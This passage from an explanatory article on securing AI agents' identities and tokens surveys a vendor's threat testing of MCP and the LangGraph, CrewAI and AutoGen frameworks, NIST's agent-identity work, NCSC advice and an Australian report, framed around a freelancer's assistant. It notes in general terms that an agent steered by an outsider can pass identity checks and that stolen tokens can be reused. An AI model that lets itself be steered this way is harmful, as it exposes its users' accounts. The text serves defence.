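
Their ratings come from reading the specifications, and they sell a product that fills the gap. A separate table also rates MCP differently on three of the eight requirements: key changes, revocation and logs. Among the agent frameworks, they tested LangGraph but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. All three frameworks were open to all four threats with their default settings. MCP partly prevented the reuse of stolen tokens, because it limits each token to one server.

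Official work on this problem is still at an early stage. Ganesan reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has begun a project on identity for software and AI agents and has published a concept paper and a summary of the comments it received. The concept paper proposes work, so it doesn't yet give the freelancer rules to follow. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) already advises organisations not to trust a request just because it comes from inside their network, but an agent steered by an outsider can pass the identity checks it calls for.

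Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged stronger controls for agentic AI, according to an Infosecurity Magazine headline. The centre's David C is more specific and advises limiting the damage that a confused model can do.

The Australian government commissioned the report by Reid and colleagues. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it advises organisations to identify which agents they control themselves and where they depend on other organisations or public infrastructure. For the freelancer, that would mean finding out before an attack whom to call at each service and which of her assistant's tokens only that service can cancel.
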